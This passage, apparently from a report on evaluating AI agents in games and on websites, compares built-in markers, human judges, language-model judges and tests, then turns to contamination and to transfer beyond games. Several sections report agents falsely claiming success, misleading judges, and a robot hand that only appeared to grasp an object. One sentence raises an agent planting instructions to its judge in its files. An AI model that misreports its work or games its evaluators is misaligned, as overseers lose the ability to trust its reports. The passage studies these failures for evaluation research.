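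The same method would work for the NetHack agent. The evaluator could show it the score in two runs, telling it in one to score points and in the other to get as deep as it can and survive. If it stays near the entrance only when told to score points, the instruction explains its behaviour. If it stays there in both runs, the evaluator still has to check whether it can go deeper, because an agent that dies whenever it descends may be staying near the entrance for lack of skill rather than for the points.

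## Are built-in markers better than judgement by people or language models?

Minecraft can count the logs a player has collected, but it has no variable for whether a new house suits the village around it. Assessing that requires a judge, meaning a person or language model that reviews a recording, transcript or finished product and decides how well the agent did. Markers are usually cheaper and produce the same result every time. Judges can assess qualities that nobody knows how to program, but they make mistakes, which agents can learn to exploit. Which is better depends mainly on what evidence of success is available to each.

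### Judging a house in Minecraft

The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 set four Minecraft tasks that have no usable score. Agents had to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen two farm animals beside a village house, and build a new house in the village's style without damaging the village. The organisers wanted goals that a program can't easily recognise, because many real tasks are like this (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*). Entrants received written descriptions and recordings of people doing the tasks, but no reward signal.

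The organisers recorded every agent in the same test worlds. A judge then watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better attempt or called a draw. This is easier than scoring each attempt separately, since it's hard to say what score a half-finished animal pen deserves.

A rating system called TrueSkill turned these choices into scores. It estimates each agent's skill on a task, along with the uncertainty of that estimate. Before averaging the four tasks, the organisers put the estimates on a common scale:

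normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Here x is the agent's estimated skill, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the agents' estimates on that task. Dividing by σ alone would exaggerate tiny differences on a task where every agent does about equally badly. If σ were 0.1, a lead of 0.2 would become 2, which could decide the competition. A minimum divisor of 1 keeps the lead at 0.2.

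The formula doesn't stop one task from deciding the result. KAIROS, the winning team of 2021, averaged 0.67 because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, while its average on the other three was just below zero. So evaluators who use judges still have to decide how much each task should count, as they do with milestones.

The next table shows some average scores from 2022, which come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023).

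| Player | Average normalised score |
|---|---|
| Two human experts | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, in second place | 0.13 |
| Organisers' agent, which imitates people | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The experts came far ahead and the random agent came last, so the judges could clearly recognise large differences in quality.

The judges also answered specific questions about each pair of recordings, and their answers, reported in *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), show how much a yes-or-no marker would have missed. GoUp's agent made waterfalls nearly as reliably as the experts, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures. In the cave task, it went to places where caves were likely but often failed to find one. This suggests its main weakness was recognising caves rather than navigating.

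Recordings have limits too, because a viewer can't see whether an agent relies on hand-written scripts. The organisers wanted to encourage agents that learn from human feedback, but GoUp relied partly on such scripts. The organisers gave separate prizes for research, and one went to KAIROS, which followed the competition's aim closely that year but scored slightly below the organisers' own agent.

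### What human comparisons cost

For the 2022 competition, 65 paid online workers made 3,049 usable comparisons in 273 hours. This cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per comparison. The workers had to pass a quiz about Minecraft and justify each choice in writing. The written reasons helped the organisers remove another 417 answers that were low quality, such as duplicates and irrelevant text.

Many of the remaining comparisons ended in draws. Judges called a draw in 28% of comparisons for the cave and 44% for both the pen and the house, so the organisers collected extra judgements for the last two. In 2021 the share of draws had been 80%. Better agents may explain some of the drop, but the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges.

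The 17 players appeared in about 360 comparisons each, on average. Evaluating a new agent in as many comparisons would cost about $1,750 at the same price. Milani and colleagues published the recordings and verdicts so that researchers can compare a new agent with the old ones without judging the old ones again.

Once someone has written a program that checks an inventory, it costs almost nothing to run. This matters most during development, when a team may want to test hundreds of versions. In 2021 the public leaderboard had too few human judgements to be reliable, and the final ranking was completely different. Entrants therefore had no good way to tell during the competition whether a change had helped.

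Comparisons are also less repeatable than markers. The top three teams of 2021 scored 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55, and Shah and colleagues thought a second round of judging could plausibly reorder them. The fourth team scored only 0.05, so its gap from the top three is more reliable. Scores from different years can't be compared because each depends on which other agents took part, whereas eight Pokémon badges represent the same eight victories in any year.

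Milani and colleagues looked in the human recordings for signs of progress that are easier to measure. The number of right-clicks, for example, roughly tracks the number of blocks a player places, and people made about 180 when building a house. An agent that never right-clicks has certainly not built a house, but 180 clicks don't prove that it has, since it may have scattered the blocks around the village. The researchers suggest monitoring such figures during training but warn against training agents to increase them.

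Even their label for a successful recording, a simple marker, can be wrong in both directions. It counts an attempt as successful if the player ended it, rather than dying or running out of time. One player quit within two seconds, probably by accident, and the label counts this as a success. In 67 other recordings, the player found a cave but kept exploring instead of ending the attempt, so the label doesn't count these as successes.

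### How often are judges wrong?

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges of agents that use websites. Experts decided whether each of 1,302 attempts by four agents, at tasks such as shopping and posting on forums, had succeeded. Two experts labelled a subset of the attempts and agreed 89.3% of the time, so even the expert labels are not certain.

The researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of 12 language-model judges and with the rule-based checks that the website benchmarks normally use. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that the experts judged successful. Recall is the share of real successes that the evaluator accepted. The last two columns follow from these figures.

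| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Successes found, out of 100 | Failures accepted alongside them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-4o, the most precise judge | 69.8% | 83.1% | 83 | 36 |

The rules missed nearly half of the successes, while the judge accepted about three times as many failures as the rules did. One rule required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence containing it. Badges are less prone to this problem because a game records them the same way however the player wins. The problem can still affect a list of milestones that assumes one route through the game.

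The judges had different weaknesses. An agent asked to buy cereal found the right box but never bought it, and a judge wrote that it had. Judges were also poor at detecting harm. When GPT-4o mini reported that an agent had caused unwanted side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time.

Errors like these can change agents' rankings as well as their scores. On WebArena, one of the website benchmarks, the experts gave the GPT-4o agent a higher success rate than the Qwen2.5-VL agent (42.3% to 33.3%). Qwen scored higher under both the rules (29.5% to 25.6%) and the GPT-4o judge (52.6% to 50.0%). The judge evidently didn't favour its own model here, although earlier research has found that language models tend to rate their own writing and longer answers more highly.

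High agreement figures can be misleading too. Jiayi Pan and others reported in 2024 that their best judge agreed with WebArena's rules 80.6% of the time, but Lù and colleagues' results show that those rules are a poor standard. In the 2021 BASALT competition, one team trained a network that predicted the better of two clips with over 80% accuracy, yet using its predictions as a reward didn't visibly improve the team's agent. The network had learned from automatic labels, such as preferring any human clip to any agent's clip. It is much easier to recognise that a person plays better than a weak agent than to tell which of two weak agents has improved.

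More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists, although newer judges should be better than those of early 2025. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 1,730 failed attempts at simulated customer-service tasks. The share in which the agent confidently reported success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. Qwen reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. According to a summary by Park and Choi, Advani tried five judges with five different prompts, and no combination detected these false reports reliably.

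False reports made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. They made up only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks also differed in other ways, but the gap suggests that independent access to the facts helps a great deal.

### When the judge can't see the result

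The cereal judge missed something it could have noticed. An experiment from July 2026 isolates a different problem, in which the judge has no access to the result. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website to get more visitors to sign up. The task works like a game with a hidden score. A program simulated the visitors and calculated sign-ups from four features of the site: whether it had a clear button, the page size, the text length, and the number of steps to sign up.

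After each edit, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it. The first relied on the agent's report. The second was a stronger language model that read all the files, the latest changes and its own past verdicts. Its instructions were to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions. The third kept an edit only if the simulated sign-ups rose. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six edits, for a total of 54 edits.

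The agent claimed an improvement all 54 times, but 56% of the edits brought none. The table gives averages per run. The site had about 33 sign-ups at the start.

| Evaluator | Edits kept | Kept edits that brought no improvement | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 6.0 | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 3.0 | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Sign-up count | 2.7 | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

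The 0% in the last row is true by definition, because this evaluator rejected every edit that didn't raise the count. The judge's 44% error rate is a real finding, and every edit it wrongly kept made the site worse. Keeping edits at random would have given an error rate of about 56%, so the judge's careful reading helped only a little. The judge also rejected over a third of the edits that raised sign-ups.

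The agent's reasons were sensible. It kept a short customer endorsement above the sign-up button because the endorsement seemed to add no clutter, but sign-ups fell by 10. It could not have predicted from the files how these visitors would react. Park and Choi call the result a "progress mirage", because the record shows one improvement after another while the site gets worse.

The researchers then changed the task so that success depended on five requirements anyone could check by reading the site, such as having an email field and exactly three steps. The same judge now kept no useless edits. When the agent's own report was trusted instead, 50% of the kept edits still brought no improvement. Cheating in code is also often visible to anyone who reads it, and Park and Choi cite similar evidence from EvilGenie, a 2025 coding benchmark where a language-model judge was very good at detecting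 cheating and hidden tests added little.

This was a small pilot with one agent model and one judge model. The judge's 44% is four of nine kept edits, and even if each edit were an independent test, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The researchers also changed their definition of an error after writing their draft plan. The original definition counted only edits with exactly no effect, so it would have ignored harmful edits and given all three evaluators a rate of zero on the first task. The new definition is more sensible, but the result depends on the change and needs to be repeated.

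The size of the judge's error also depends on how the researchers designed the simulated visitors. They assumed that plausible edits often fail, which has some support from real website experiments, where by some reports about two-thirds of the ideas that experts like bring no benefit. Even so, 44% is not a general error rate for language-model judges. The contrast between the two tasks is more informative, because it suggests that a better judge won't help much when the necessary evidence is missing, and that an ordinary judge may be enough when the evidence is readily available.

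Most game milestones resemble the second task, because a badge or a new area appears on the screen. A judge watching the recording can recognise it, but one reading only the agent's notes may miss it. Early moves in a strategy game are closer to the first task, because the screen and the current score may not show whether an investment will help later.

The experiment also exposed a weakness in the marker. When the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, the sign-up count rose by seven. The judge rejected this edit because it would let in unverified users, and the analysis recorded the rejection as a mistake. Many site owners would agree with the judge. The count was exact and the agent couldn't alter it directly, but it didn't measure whether the sign-ups were genuine.

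### Agents that only look successful

Judges can also shape an agent's training, in which case the agent may learn to produce whatever the judge mistakes for success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example from a project with DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short clips and from each pair picked the one closer to the goal. An algorithm worked out a reward that explained these choices, and the agent trained on it.

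The method worked well for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to define. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour to make. The researchers spent two hours writing their own reward for the same task, and it produced a less elegant flip.

A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people judging the clips saw a flat image and approved, so training reinforced what looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

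A marker for contact between the hand and the object would have revealed the trick immediately, but it might have had its own loophole, since a hand can touch an object without holding it. A camera at another angle would have helped the judges in much the same way as the lines.

Language models can mislead a judge with words as well. In one example from Lù and colleagues, an agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim. Another agent opened the wrong product and described it as the right one, and the judge agreed. A program that reads a game's variables avoids this problem because it doesn't use the agent's explanation. It can still record a false event, as happened with the phantom crafting table in Minecraft.

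An evaluator can reduce the risk by hiding the agent's commentary and showing the judge only the agent's actions and their results. However, the judge then can't see commentary that may explain why an agent failed. An agent could also still try to influence the judge by putting instructions to it in the files the agent produces. Park and Choi mention this possibility but didn't see it happen.

### Milestones written by people and checked by software

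People can decide what counts as progress and leave the checking to a program. *UnityBench-Mini3D* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that build parts of games in Unity, a widely used game engine. Each of its 77 tasks gives the agent an unfinished project and a written description of what to add, such as a firework explosion or realistic wheels for a vehicle. People wrote 1,178 tests for the tasks. Some tests inspect the finished project, checking details such as whether an object has the right settings, and others run the game and check what happens.

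A task's score is the share of its tests that pass, and the benchmark averages these scores over all tasks. The agent can't see the tests while it works, which makes it harder to pass them without doing what the description asks.

Six Unity experts designed the tasks, and five other developers joined them to review each one until all 11 approved. The team also checked that an expert's solution scored 100%, to catch tests that are impossible to pass, and that the untouched project scored 0%, to catch tests that give credit for work the agent didn't do. The tests could still reject a good solution nobody had thought of, as the rule about Acadia National Park did. Asking other experts to solve the tasks in their own way would test for this.

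Zhou and colleagues ran 21 models in nine harnesses, and the average score was 80.9% on easy tasks and 35.2% on hard ones. The separate tests show which requirements an agent missed, but a judge's overall mark might not.

Agents like these are so expensive to run that having a person carefully review each finished project may add little to the total cost. In one harness, Claude Opus 5 cost about $50 per task, ten times the price of a human comparison in BASALT. Tests are still much cheaper to repeat, but a person could judge whether the firework's explosion looks good, which is hard to write a test for.

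Another mixed design uses a rule and a language-model judge to score every attempt, and sends only some attempts to people. Rules and judges tend to err in opposite directions, so people should first review the attempts on which the two disagree. They should also check a random sample of the attempts on which the two agree, because both can be wrong, for example by missing the same exploit.

### Choosing a method for a goal

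Built-in markers suit goals that the game defines, such as earning a badge or reaching a place. If the evaluator can read the right variable, it gives an exact answer, and using a judge instead adds cost and error. This is why Ouyang and colleagues score GameWorld from the game's state. People are still useful for checking how an agent reached a goal, since most of the exploits in trained agents were discovered when someone watched a recording.

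Human comparison suits goals that depend on taste or on many small details, such as building a house in the style of its village. It works best for a final evaluation of a few agents that differ clearly. When the goal also includes a limit, such as not damaging the village, the evaluator should assess it separately, as TextQuests does with harm. Milani and colleagues expected even BASALT's random agent to do well at avoiding harm.

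Tests written by people suit products with clear requirements, such as a working jump or a menu that responds to clicks. A goal outside the product, such as attracting users, needs to be measured directly, preferably with a second measure of quality to catch changes like the missing email check.

Language-model judges are most useful when there are too many attempts for people to review and the evidence is visible but hard to describe in code. An adventure game with no readable variables is a good example, provided the judge sees the screen and not only the agent's account of it. Before relying on such a judge, the evaluator should compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of each agent's attempts. One overall accuracy figure isn't enough, because the judge's error can differ between agents. In the WebArena results, the judge overstated the Qwen agent's success rate by 19 percentage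 points and the GPT-4o agent's by only 8, which reversed their order.

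## Does progress in a game show a more general ability?

People who cite a game result may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The agent is good at this game | Several runs from different starting conditions, with the harness and budget stated |
| The agent is good at unfamiliar games | Results on games it can't have learned about, with no preparation for each one |
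| The agent is good at long tasks outside games | Results on those tasks, from the same agent |

### Fifty-seven games, learned separately

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) presented Agent57, the first agent to beat the standard human baseline on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection. Earlier agents had very high averages but failed completely on a few games. MuZero, for example, had a higher mean human-normalised score than Agent57 (5,662% against 4,766%) but played the game Venture no better than chance. To stop very high scores on some games from hiding such failures, the researchers also averaged the scores after capping each game at 100%. On that measure, Agent57 scored 100% and MuZero 89.9%.

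Agent57's learning method was general, in that the same algorithm with the same settings could learn any of the 57 games. But Agent57 started learning each game with an untrained network, whereas a person who has played 56 Atari games brings some experience to the next. To show that Agent57 was good at unfamiliar games, the researchers would have had to train it on some games and test it on others.

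Agent57 also needed a lot of practice. It passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it on Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play at 60 frames per second. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's score on another game, Alien, as 3,094 after 1 billion frames and 252,890 after 90 billion.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents trained on Atari games with deep reinforcement learning perform when a game changes slightly. The changes should have made the games easier, or at least no harder. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, all the cars stood still. In Pong, the opponent's paddle stayed still after it returned the ball. The paddle normally follows the ball, and earlier research had found that agents use the paddle's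 position to locate the ball.

Every type of agent did worse, on average, across about 30 variations of 17 games than on the originals. In a separate test, 128 people adapted much better, though the comparison slightly favours them because they could keep learning while they played the altered game. One type of agent, IMPALA, stayed above expert human level on average despite its drop. Agent57 was not in the study, but it learned in broadly the same way, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would have handled even small changes.

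### How researchers test for contamination

A single language model can play Pokémon, NetHack and a text adventure without separate training for each, but it may have read walkthroughs of all three. A badge it wins in Pokémon is still real progress in that game, but the possible contamination makes the badge weaker evidence that the model could play games nobody has written about.

One test is to ask models what they know about the game. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) asked about the steps needed to progress through Pokémon Red and Crystal, and the models recalled nearly all of them. GPT-5, for example, knew that the guards blocking the way into Saffron City let the player through in exchange for a drink, and that a vending machine on the roof of a department store sells one. A new player has to discover this by exploring.

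Recall shows that a model could rely on memory, but not that it does. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of six well-known games, therefore compared recall with scores. One of its games is Ace Attorney, in which the player is a defence lawyer who exposes contradictions in testimony. The researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from two of its cases, then measured how closely the results matched the real script. Models with a closer match scored higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.77. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.)

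This correlation could arise even if no model used its memory of the script, because stronger models tend to both remember more and reason better. Memory also can't explain all of the differences in score, since OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the script almost equally well, but o1 scored 26 and Claude 6.

The researchers then made memory less useful by replacing names with labels such as "Lawyer 1", paraphrasing the text, telling the models to forget what they knew of the game, and requiring them to explain each action. Among six models, the correlation between script similarity and score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The remaining correlation is not statistically significant, but with only six models its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be zero or as high as before. *lmgame-Bench* therefore goes too far in concluding that the correlation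 disappeared.

In a second check, six models tried to restore the order of ten shuffled frames from the start of the first level of Super Mario Bros. The most accurate got 31% right, compared with 9% for random ordering, and accuracy had no statistically significant relationship with rank in the game. This is weak evidence either way, because there were again only six models and a model might work out part of the order from the pictures alone.

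### Pokémon and Tuxemon

Evaluators can also compare a famous game with an obscure one of the same type. Fujinuma and colleagues paired Pokémon with Tuxemon, a little-known open-source game in which players also collect and battle creatures. Ten models edited a working run of each game to reach the first gym sooner. The rank correlation between the two games was −0.18, so a model's rank in one barely predicted its rank in the other. The researchers conclude that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one, and consider this consistent with contamination.

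Ten models are too few to support so firm a conclusion. The 95% interval for the correlation is roughly −0.7 to 0.5, so a moderately strong positive relationship is still possible.

A bigger problem is that the models hardly differed on Pokémon, where none improved the starting run by more than 1%. If such small differences are mostly luck, the Pokémon ranking would not predict anything, including a second attempt at Pokémon. Statisticians describe this effect with the formula

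observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests, meaning how strongly each test's scores would correlate with scores from a repeat of the same test. Suppose the reliability is 0.2 for Pokémon and 0.8 for Tuxemon. Even if both games tested exactly the same ability, the observed correlation would average only about 0.4, and with ten models it could easily be negative.

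The starting runs differed too. The Pokémon run was about 50% longer, and one of the two may have had more waste that was easy to remove. The evidence for contamination is mixed. Every model found at least one faster run in Pokémon, while four of the ten never submitted a run that reached the Tuxemon gym, as one would expect if familiarity helps. But the largest improvements were in Tuxemon, 6.9% for GLM 5.3 and 5.9% for Grok 4.6.

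Repeating each test would show how reliable the rankings are. Using several pairs of games would also help. So would having the models play live, since knowing the story of Pokémon is probably more useful for finding the gym than for trimming frames from a run that already reaches it.

### Games that no model has read about

The most direct way to avoid contamination is to write new games and keep them private. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with 70 short text games, 21 of which are now public. A player sees a line or so of symbols, picks from a few actions, and must work out both the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, the player can build a bridge, but it is too short for the last barrier, and the player must discover that standing on a certain symbol triples the bridge's length. Many of the games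 include a sandbox where players can experiment without using up their steps.

| Player | Games won (of 70) |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50 |
| Best of eight models on each game | 57 |
| At least one person, on a first attempt | 70 |

Opus 5's 50 wins are good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games, because it can't have read about any of them. The wins don't measure its success rate on new games in general, since the designers aimed for games at the limit of what models could do. Most models also played each game only once.

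The human figure means that at least one person beat each game, not that a typical person would beat all 70. The players came partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some spent more than an hour on one game. The closest comparison counts a game as won if any of the eight models beat it, which narrows the gap from 20 games to 13. Most of the remaining gap is in the 20 hardest games, where the models together won nine.

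Battleday and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and goal, but no advice on strategy. With this description, it won 69 games instead of 18, so its main difficulty was evidently discovering the rules rather than using them. The result also suggests how much contamination could matter, because a model that has read a game's walkthrough starts with much the same information. An evaluator who didn't know that Gemini had been given the rules would have thought it far better at discovering them than Opus 5.

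Success on one set of unfamiliar games doesn't guarantee success on another. Prime Agent, which runs Opus 5 in a more elaborate harness, scored 95.5% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, but on the 20 hardest games of DiG-bench it did no better than Opus 5 in a basic harness. This may be partly because ARC-AGI-3 also tests how well a model reads a grid. When Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all five in about as many steps as people.

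These games are short enough that the complete record of a game usually fits in a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. On the levels that both Gemini and people beat, Gemini took 46 steps on average. DiG-bench therefore tests whether an agent can learn new rules, but not whether it can keep to a plan for thousands of steps.

### Unfamiliar Pokémon

For longer unfamiliar games, Ashok and colleagues used Pokémon Brown and Pokémon Prism, which fans made by altering official games. Both have new regions and a full set of badges. Models that recalled nearly every step of the official games recalled less than 30% of the steps in these two.

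The researchers then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play, using a harness with maps, memory and several levels of planning but no information from the game's memory. On the first frame of Pokémon Red, it planned to walk out of town to trigger a scene with Professor Oak, whom it had not yet met. Within 100 rounds of planning and acting, it had chosen a creature, beaten its rival and reached the next city. It later forgot that it already had a creature and got stuck trying to choose another.

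In Pokémon Brown, the same agent wandered in and out of houses and never left the starting town. A player has to walk south to the next town to get a first creature, but the agent fell into a loop before trying this. The results for Crystal and Prism were similar.

The plan on the first frame is clear evidence that the agent used prior knowledge of Pokémon Red. This knowledge may not explain the whole difference, because the openings also differ in design. In Red, walking toward the edge of the first town is enough to make the professor appear, while Brown requires a longer trip. The researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the agent a walkthrough of Brown, much as Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini the rules. If the agent then got as far as it did in Red, missing knowledge would be the likely cause of the difference.

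The study also used a fast, inexpensive model, so it doesn't show how the strongest models would do. Claude Fable 5 has finished FireRed, but that game is thoroughly documented. Testing a model of that strength on Brown or Prism would give much better evidence of how well such models play long, unfamiliar games.

Ashok and colleagues also tested whether experience in one game helps in its sequel. An exploration program played the first game in each of five series, and the model Gemma-4-31B turned the most unusual moments into a written guide. On 500 short tasks across the ten games, Gemma completed 40.7% without the guides and 41.5% with them. The guides helped in some sequels, such as Sword of Hope 2, where completion rose from 66% to 72%, but in Pokémon Crystal completion fell by about a sixth. Lessons from one game can apparently mislead an agent even in its sequel.

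### From games to other work

Researchers have looked for links between games and other tasks by checking whether models that do well in games also do well elsewhere, and by training models on games to see what else improves.

*lmgame-Bench* compared eight models' game results with their scores on 20 other benchmarks. Results in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with mathematics and coding scores. Ace Attorney results correlated with language scores, and Candy Crush results with coding scores. These links are plausible, but the main analysis covered five games and therefore 100 correlations. About five of them would look statistically significant by chance even if no real link existed.

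The researchers also fitted a formula that predicts each model's rank in a game from its ranks in language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predicted and real ranks had a correlation of 0.93 for Sokoban but only 0.25 for 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. Even the Sokoban result is weak evidence, because the formula has six adjustable numbers and was fitted to only eight models. Stronger evidence would require the formula to predict the ranks of models that weren't used to fit it.

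The researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on a simplified Sokoban and another on a simplified Tetris. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, shown as a 2D table | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| WebShop (finding and buying a product) | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
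| BIRD (writing database queries) | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Training on games helped with planning and shopping, but not with mathematics or database queries. The shopping result is the closest to practical work, but much of the gain in the table probably came from learning to cope with the test's format, which required the model to write out its thoughts in a fixed way before acting. Without that requirement, the untrained model succeeded 37.9% of the time, twice the table's rate for the Sokoban-trained model, which had to use the format. Sokoban training raised the rate without the format only to 43.8%, a gain small enough to be partly chance.

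Neither experiment tested agents on long tasks. A WebShop task allows at most 30 actions, and none of the 20 comparison benchmarks involves a project that would take a person days. The results therefore don't show that an agent that gets far in a game will also do well on a long software or office task.

A study could test whether progress in games shows a more general ability by giving the same agents both games and practical work. The games should be new, private and thousands of steps long. The work might include adding a feature to a large program or reconciling a year of accounts. Each agent would need several attempts at every task, with the same tools and budget, and the evaluators would have to check the finished work without relying on the agent's report.

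A simple correlation between the two sets of results wouldn't be enough, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. The useful question is whether game results add anything to what a cheap test of short questions already predicts. A partial correlation estimates this:

r(g, w | s) = [r(g, w) − r(g, s) × r(w, s)] / √[(1 − r(g, s)²) × (1 − r(w, s)²)]

Suppose agents' game results correlate at 0.70 with their results on long work, while their scores on short questions correlate at 0.80 with game results and 0.85 with results on long work. The partial correlation between game results and results on long work, controlling for short-question scores, is then only about 0.06, so game results would add almost nothing to a prediction based on short-question scores.

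The study would also need nearly 50 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.4, and more in practice, because models from the same developer tend to resemble each other. If the researchers fitted their predictions on older models and tested them on newer ones, they would also learn whether the relationship lasts as models improve.
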